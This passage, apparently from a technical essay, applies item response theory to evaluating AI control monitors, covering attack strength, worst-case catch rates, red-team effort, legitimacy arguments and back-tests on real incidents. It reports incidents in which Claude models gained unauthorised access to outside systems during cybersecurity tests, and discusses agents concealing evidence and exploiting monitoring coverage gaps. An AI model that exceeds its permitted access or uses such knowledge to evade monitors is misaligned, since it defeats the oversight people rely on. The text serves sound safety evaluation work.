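|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Monitor 2 | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Monitor 3 | 70% | 80% | 90% |

Monitor 1 beats monitor 2 on two of the three attack types, monitor 2 beats monitor 3 on two, and monitor 3 beats monitor 1 on two. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives the same construction with three raters, each of whom has a consistent ranking, so the cycle appears only when their rankings are pooled. Ranking by average catch rate avoids the cycle, but here it gives a three-way tie at 80% and hides that each monitor has a different weakness.

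An apparent cycle can also be noise. If three players are equally good and chance decides who leads in each pairing, two of the eight outcomes are cycles, so a cycle will appear a quarter of the time. Playing more matches shrinks these chance leads. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), each pair of language models played 20,000 hands of poker to limit the effect of luck. Elo is also often adequate in practice. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, 2026) compared ranking methods on simulated data and on Atari-playing agents. It found that Elo consistently reduced ranking errors despite its known flaws, although a newer method did better on the Atari data.

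### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to report a skill profile, with a separate θ for each type of attack. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends separate scores when a test mixes ordinary and adversarial items. Separate estimates are less precise, because each uses fewer attacks. A monitor that catches 90% of 200 attacks has a skill estimate with a standard error of 0.24 logits. If the attacks divide equally into four types, each skill has a standard error of 0.47, and reducing it to 0.24 takes 800 attacks in total. Each type also needs its own links between studies, because an anchor attack of one type provides no information about the scale of another.

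A multidimensional model estimates the skills together. With two skills it is:

logit P(catch) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b

Each attack now has two discriminations, which describe how much it depends on each skill. The evaluator can estimate all of them from the data or decide in advance which attacks belong to which skill. On HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues needed 2,631 parameters for a three-dimensional model that estimated them all and 1,039 for one with the attack types fixed in advance, and the smaller model predicted better (0.258 versus 0.284). Evaluators who already label attacks by policy and task can use those labels to fix the types.

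The number of monitors limits how many dimensions a study can estimate more than the number of attacks does. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* fitted several statistical models to results from nine language models, holding out a tenth of the model-item combinations. The statistical models with two or three dimensions fitted the remaining results best in all four test categories but predicted the held-out ones worst. With two dimensions, the typical error in a predicted pass rate was 27 to 31 percentage points, compared with 22 to 26 for the Rasch model, which has one dimension. The studies that found several dimensions used 81 and 134 language models and a wider range of items. A study with five monitors is much closer in size to the one with nine language models.

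Holding out every verdict for one pairing of monitor and policy is a harder test of the model than holding out single verdicts at random. When evaluators hold out single verdicts, the model has usually been fitted to the same monitor's verdicts on other attacks from the same policy. Holding out the whole pairing is also closer to the prediction that evaluators usually want.

A third option keeps one skill value per monitor and one strength value per policy, and adds an interaction term for each pairing. Five monitors and four policies have 20 pairings. The ordinary model uses eight free values for them and the interactions add the remaining 12, so the full model can fit any 20 catch rates exactly and the data can't test it. The usual solution is partial pooling, which also estimates the interactions' standard deviation. The larger this standard deviation is, the less reliable a prediction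 is for an untested pairing. If it is 0.8 logits and the ordinary model predicts a catch rate of 90%, the 95% range runs from 65% to 98%, not counting sampling error.

The latent space item response model replaces separate interaction terms with a map that gives each test-taker and each item a position. The chance of success falls with the distance between them. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) fitted such maps to 1,348 language models and 5,761 items of a reasoning benchmark. Items close together often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No", so part of the pattern came from models favouring particular answers. An interaction between monitors and attacks may likewise come from something other than a separate detection skill, so a map can identify interactions to investigate but cannot explain them.

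### One number for a narrow family of attacks

One number may still be enough for attacks that are similar enough. In the test with nine language models, the Rasch model gave the best predictions in three of four categories, each of which covered a single kind of behaviour. Hofmann and colleagues tried models with two to five traits on individual benchmarks and found no consistent improvement over one trait. When they put all six benchmarks on a single scale, one language model's estimated ability rose during training while the model became less truthful.

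Policy C is an example of what a usable family might look like. The GPT-5.4 monitor missed between 16.7% and 33.3% of Policy C's attacks on each of the four harmful goals with results other than task X, and the intervals overlap widely. A single strength would describe those four goals reasonably well. But this grouping leaves out task X because of its result, so an evaluator would have to define the family by some other feature and confirm it on new transcripts.

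Even the Rasch model, which predicted best, had errors of 22 to 26 points in those narrow categories, about three times what chance could explain with 40 trials per combination. It may rank test-takers correctly on average and still be badly wrong about how a particular one does on a particular item. An evaluator who reports one skill number should therefore name the policies, tasks and settings it covers, and include the size of the leftover interactions. For policy B, another team could use the result "0.6 logits better in setting 1", but an average of 0.6 and 5.7 would describe neither setting and would change with the number of transcripts from each.

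## From a skill estimate to a claim about deployment

Suppose evaluators have a connected design, enough misses, and a family of attacks narrow enough that one number can describe a monitor's skill, and they estimate that skill at θ = 3. A developer who plans to use the monitor wants to know how much harm it will miss. That also depends on which attacks the agent would make, how well the test attacks represent them, and what happens before and after the monitor reads a transcript.

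### The average attack or the strongest one

Griffin and colleagues define the quantity they would like to know as the probability that the monitor fails to flag the transcript containing a deployed agent's first dangerous action. Statisticians call such a target an estimand, to distinguish it from the estimate that a study produces. In the Rasch model, it is one minus an average over the attacks that the agent might make:

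average catch rate = Σ wⱼ / (1 + e^(−(θ − bⱼ)))

Here wⱼ is the probability that the attack has strength bⱼ. A more cautious developer might instead want the catch rate against the strongest attack that the agent could mount, with strength b_max:

worst-case catch rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b_max)))

Suppose 70% of attacks in deployment have a strength of −1, 20% a strength of 0 and 10% a strength of 1. A monitor with θ = 3 catches 98.2%, 95.3% and 88.1% respectively, so its average catch rate is 96.6% and its worst-case rate is 88.1%. If one attack in 20 instead had a strength of 3, the average would fall only to 94.3%, but the worst case would fall to 50%.

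The average suits an agent that causes harm through carelessness, without regard to the monitor, while the worst case suits one that can tell which of its attacks is most likely to get past the monitor. Griffin and colleagues examine what an agent would do, whereas much earlier work on control evaluations, including some of their own, examines what an agent could do if it were trying to subvert its monitor. That earlier approach is closer to the worst case.

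To calculate the average, evaluators have to describe the attacks they expect. For jailbreaks, Chouldechova and colleagues propose a threat model that specifies what counts as a success, a probability distribution over the attacker's goals, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. A monitor evaluation could specify the same three things, but each has to be sensible as well as precise. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting any response that contains the word "hibiscus" as harmful, which is precise but useless.

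### Attacks stronger than any in the test

If the strongest attacks in the test had a strength of 1, the monitor catches 88% of them. It would catch 50% of attacks with a strength of 3, but the data don't show whether such attacks exist. More transcripts of the same strength would not settle this, because they would only make the estimate of the monitor's skill, θ, more precise.

The evaluators can still make a conditional claim: the monitor catches at least 88% of attacks with a strength of up to 1. They can also calculate how much stronger attacks would have to become before the monitor failed a given requirement. If the developer needs a catch rate of at least 80%, the limit is:

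b = θ − ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 3 − 1.39 = 1.61

The monitor therefore has a margin of 0.61 logits over the strongest tested attack. That is small compared with the roughly 1.6 logits that extra red-team effort added to policy C's strength.

A plateau against one monitor is poor evidence that a red team has reached b_max. Between the last two levels of effort, the miss rate of the GPT-5.4 monitor barely changed for policy C (20.4% to 20.8%) or policy D (23.0% to 22.7%). Against the Qwen monitor, the same step raised policy C's rate from 13.8% to 20.4% and policy D's from 14.3% to 16.0%. The intervals on these rates are wide. Griffin and colleagues also expect that a red team with feedback from the GPT-5.4 monitor itself could produce stronger attacks.

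The strongest possible attack also depends on the agent. The agent in the deployment scenario runs on Qwen 3.8 27B, which is less capable than the monitor's model, whereas most leading developers' agents are at least as capable as their monitors. The UK AI Security Institute also found in pre-deployment tests that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). If a new agent's strongest attack were 1 logit stronger than the old agent's, the worst-case catch rate in the example would fall from 88% to 73% with the same monitor. A claim about deployment should therefore name the agent as well as the monitor.

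### Test attacks as stand-ins

The test attacks are only proxies for the behaviour that the monitor will have to catch. Griffin and colleagues give three reasons why the proxies may differ from that behaviour. The red team's procedure may produce transcripts that the deployed agent would almost never produce. The safe test environment may not resemble the one in which the agent is deployed. And the evaluators choose the harmful goal, but real harm may not resemble any goal they thought of. Using the deployed agent to produce the transcripts would remove only the first difference.

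They conclude that anyone who uses test results as evidence about deployment needs a "legitimacy argument", an explicit explanation of why results on these proxies support the claim about deployment. This argument is needed whether or not the results agree. If miss rates range from 0.5% to 23%, a developer who believes the true rate is near 0.5% has to explain why the weaker attacks are the better proxies. If all the rates are low, the developer has to explain why no other attack policy would have produced a high one.

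The most common legitimacy argument is that the test is conservative. Evaluators make choices that should raise the miss rate, such as giving the red team more time or information than a real agent would have. If the monitor still does well, these choices are supposed to compensate for any differences between the test and deployment.

Griffin and colleagues find two difficulties with this. A very conservative test may produce a high miss rate, which the developer can dismiss as unrealistic, more easily the more help the red team had. A less conservative test avoids this problem, but then it is hard to show that the test is conservative at all. Artificial features of the test transcripts can push the miss rate up or down, and evaluators discover some of these features only afterwards.

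A defender of conservative tests can reply that strong attacks do not have to resemble real behaviour to put a limit on the risk. They only have to be at least as hard to catch. If no attack in deployment is stronger than b_test, the strongest attack in the test, then for any mix of attacks:

catch rate in deployment ≥ 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b_test)))

With θ = 3 and b_test = 1, the catch rate is at least 88.1%. If a share ε of the attacks in deployment is stronger than b_test and the monitor catches none of those, the catch rate is still at least (1 − ε) × 88.1%, which is 79% for ε = 10%.

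This reply is correct but incomplete, because the test doesn't estimate ε. It also assumes a single scale of strength. Policies C and D swapped ranks between tasks, so the evaluators would need strong attacks of every kind that matters, not just one very strong policy.

A developer can make a bad result harder to explain away by committing, before the test, to a miss rate that would stop the deployment. It is more difficult to show that the test covers the behaviour that matters, and no such commitment can establish this. Real cases are the most useful evidence of coverage.

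### Back-testing on real incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. For one incident, it ran a back-test, which means running a monitor on records of past misbehaviour. The monitoring pipeline flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions in the transcript.

The 1% is a share of actions, not a catch rate for transcripts. If each action had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, a transcript with 100 actions would have a 63% chance of at least one flag. But flags within a transcript are unlikely to be independent, and Anthropic concluded that the pipeline would probably have missed the incident.

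This result matters for claims that a control evaluation is conservative. Anthropic found that the models never tried to conceal evidence of their actions, yet one incident was very hard for this pipeline to catch. Behaviour can therefore have a high b without any attempt at concealment, and a red team that works hard on concealment may still not cover it.

Back-tests can also check whether one skill number per monitor is enough for real cases. The same pipeline flagged about 50% of the actions during the attack in a second incident. A different monitor, which blocks dangerous actions in the company's coding product, would have blocked 66% of actions in the first incident and 55% in the second. This monitor's lead over the pipeline was about 5.3 logits in the first incident and 0.2 in the second. A constant difference in flagging thresholds would affect both leads equally, so it can't explain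 the change. The results don't support a single skill scale, although they cover only two incidents and the monitors have different instructions.

Evaluators could use monitors of known skill to place a deployment incident on the same strength scale as the test attacks. Suppose a monitor with θ = 3 reads an incident transcript 100 times and flags it 27 times. The logit of that flag rate is about −1, so the incident has a strength of about 4. If the strongest test attack had a strength of 1, this incident would disprove the claim that the test covered everything in deployment. An incident with a strength of 0 would not prove the claim, because a later one might be stronger than any test attack.

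Estimating a catch rate for deployment is much harder because there are so few incidents. Even if a monitor caught all four of Anthropic's incidents, its miss rate could be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level. That calculation treats the incidents as independent, but all four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Griffin and colleagues point out that a new agent may also misbehave differently from the older models behind the known incidents.

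The known incidents are also a selected group, because someone had to find them. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, overlooked a set that contained the fourth incident. A later search filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that remained. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, but it can miss the same incidents that the monitors miss.

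To see how much this could matter, suppose there are 100 real incidents, 80 easy and 20 hard. The search finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and the monitor independently catches the same shares of each:

| | Real incidents | Found by the search | Found and caught in the back-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 72 | 64.8 |
| Hard | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 65 |

The back-test gives a catch rate of 65 out of 74, or 88%. The monitor's true catch rate over all 100 incidents is 74%.

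Selection will matter more if agents learn to hide what they do. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) observes that recent incidents were easier to notice because they left extensive evidence in the agents' reasoning and in system logs. A future agent might be able to alter that evidence, so Rein recommends treating the systems that record and display agents' actions as critical to security. A back-test on an incomplete or altered record would not measure how well the monitor handles what actually happened.

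A back-test result, like any other catch rate, should be reported with a false-positive rate. Anthropic tested its cybersecurity classifiers on three incidents, and they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each. But they also triggered on the opening instructions, before the agent had done anything, and Anthropic does not use them in cybersecurity tests because they flag so much there. The high flag rates on the incidents are therefore weak evidence that the classifiers can distinguish a real attack from a permitted exercise.

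It also matters whether the monitor's developers already knew about the type of incident. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors catch these behaviours reliably, but it built them to detect this kind of escape from a test environment. A developer should test an improved monitor on incidents that played no part in improving it, for the same reason that a red team should measure its best attack on fresh runs.

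### Latent ability and average performance

Even when the attacks are representative, evaluators have to decide which number to treat as the monitor's ability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every AI evaluation assumes a theory of capability, usually without stating it. Most evaluations follow classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error, and the true score is average performance on the items. Latent-trait models instead treat θ as the ability.

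The two can rank monitors differently. Suppose two monitors read the same 20 attacks, all with b = 0. Ten have a discrimination of 0.5 and ten have a discrimination of 2:

| | Caught, a = 0.5 | Caught, a = 2 | Catch rate | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 70% | 0.34 |
| Monitor 2 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 65% | 0.45 |

Monitor 1 has the higher catch rate, but monitor 2 has the higher θ because catches of the more discriminating attacks count for four times as much. With so few attacks, neither lead is reliable. If the two-parameter model is correct, the disagreement will disappear with enough data, because a higher θ means a higher chance of catching each attack. A disagreement that persists suggests that the model is wrong.

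Jo and Wilson compared the two approaches on seven open language models and eight tasks. The rankings were generally consistent, so the choice of theory may often have little effect on the order. It had more effect on what the scores meant. One model was equally accurate on two tasks, but its estimated ability was lower on one of them because that task had easier questions.

Some theories do not assume a single ability. In a cognitive diagnostic model, a test-taker either has or lacks each of several skills, and some items require more than one. Suppose a monitor needs two skills to catch a certain attack: understanding the code and knowing the company's access rules. A monitor with both skills might catch it 95% of the time, and a monitor with only one might catch it 10% of the time, by guessing. Under this theory, excellent code reading cannot make up for ignorance of the rules, whereas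 it can in a model that adds skills together.

The average catch rate over the expected attacks supports a claim about deployment more directly than θ does. θ helps predict that average when the expected mix of attacks differs from the test's. Jo and Wilson discuss the view that tests should be judged by how well they predict real outcomes, and agree that a score's interpretability should not replace that standard. Before deployment, however, evaluators of monitors have few real outcomes to check predictions against.

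Jo and Wilson also warn that an AI system's answers can shift systematically with the wording of its input, its settings and the surrounding context. The usual theories treat these shifts as random noise. Suppose real transcripts are much longer than test transcripts, and the extra length lowers a monitor's logit by 1. Its catch rate on attacks with a strength of 1 would fall from 88% to 73%, a drop that the standard error of θ does not cover. Evaluators can remedy this by varying such conditions in the test, as Griffin and colleagues suggest for transcript length.

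### Thresholds, coverage and human review

A deployed monitor may need a stricter threshold than it had in the test. A developer with a million harmless transcripts would have 50,000 false alarms to check at a 5% false-positive rate, and 1,000 at 0.1%. But under the normal-curve assumptions used earlier, a monitor that catches 80% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate catches only 27% at 0.1%. The developer could use a second monitor to check the first one's flags, but the evaluators should then test the two together.

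Catching an attack that tries to evade the monitor is also only one of the four links in the framework METR published in October 2026. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) makes a similar division for independent evaluators who work inside a developer. It lists six claims to test, including separate claims that monitors cover all internal uses of AI, that they would detect a rogue agent, and that they can be trusted. A skill estimate is evidence mainly for the claim about detecting a rogue agent.

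For a single attack, the chance that people recognise it is a product:

P(recognised) = P(covered) × P(monitor works, if covered) × P(flagged, if it works) × P(reviewer recognises it, if flagged)

Suppose these probabilities are 95%, 98%, 88% and 90%, which gives a product of 74%. A perfect monitor would raise it only to 84%, because the other three links would still fail as often.

Anthropic's incidents are an example of missing coverage. They took place in an outside partner's test environment where the company's monitors were not running, so the back-tests measured what those monitors would have caught if they had been. Coverage is also easy to overestimate. If monitors read 95% of all transcripts but an agent does half of its harmful work in the other 5%, coverage of harmful work is only 50%. With the other links unchanged, the chance that people recognise an attack would be 39%.
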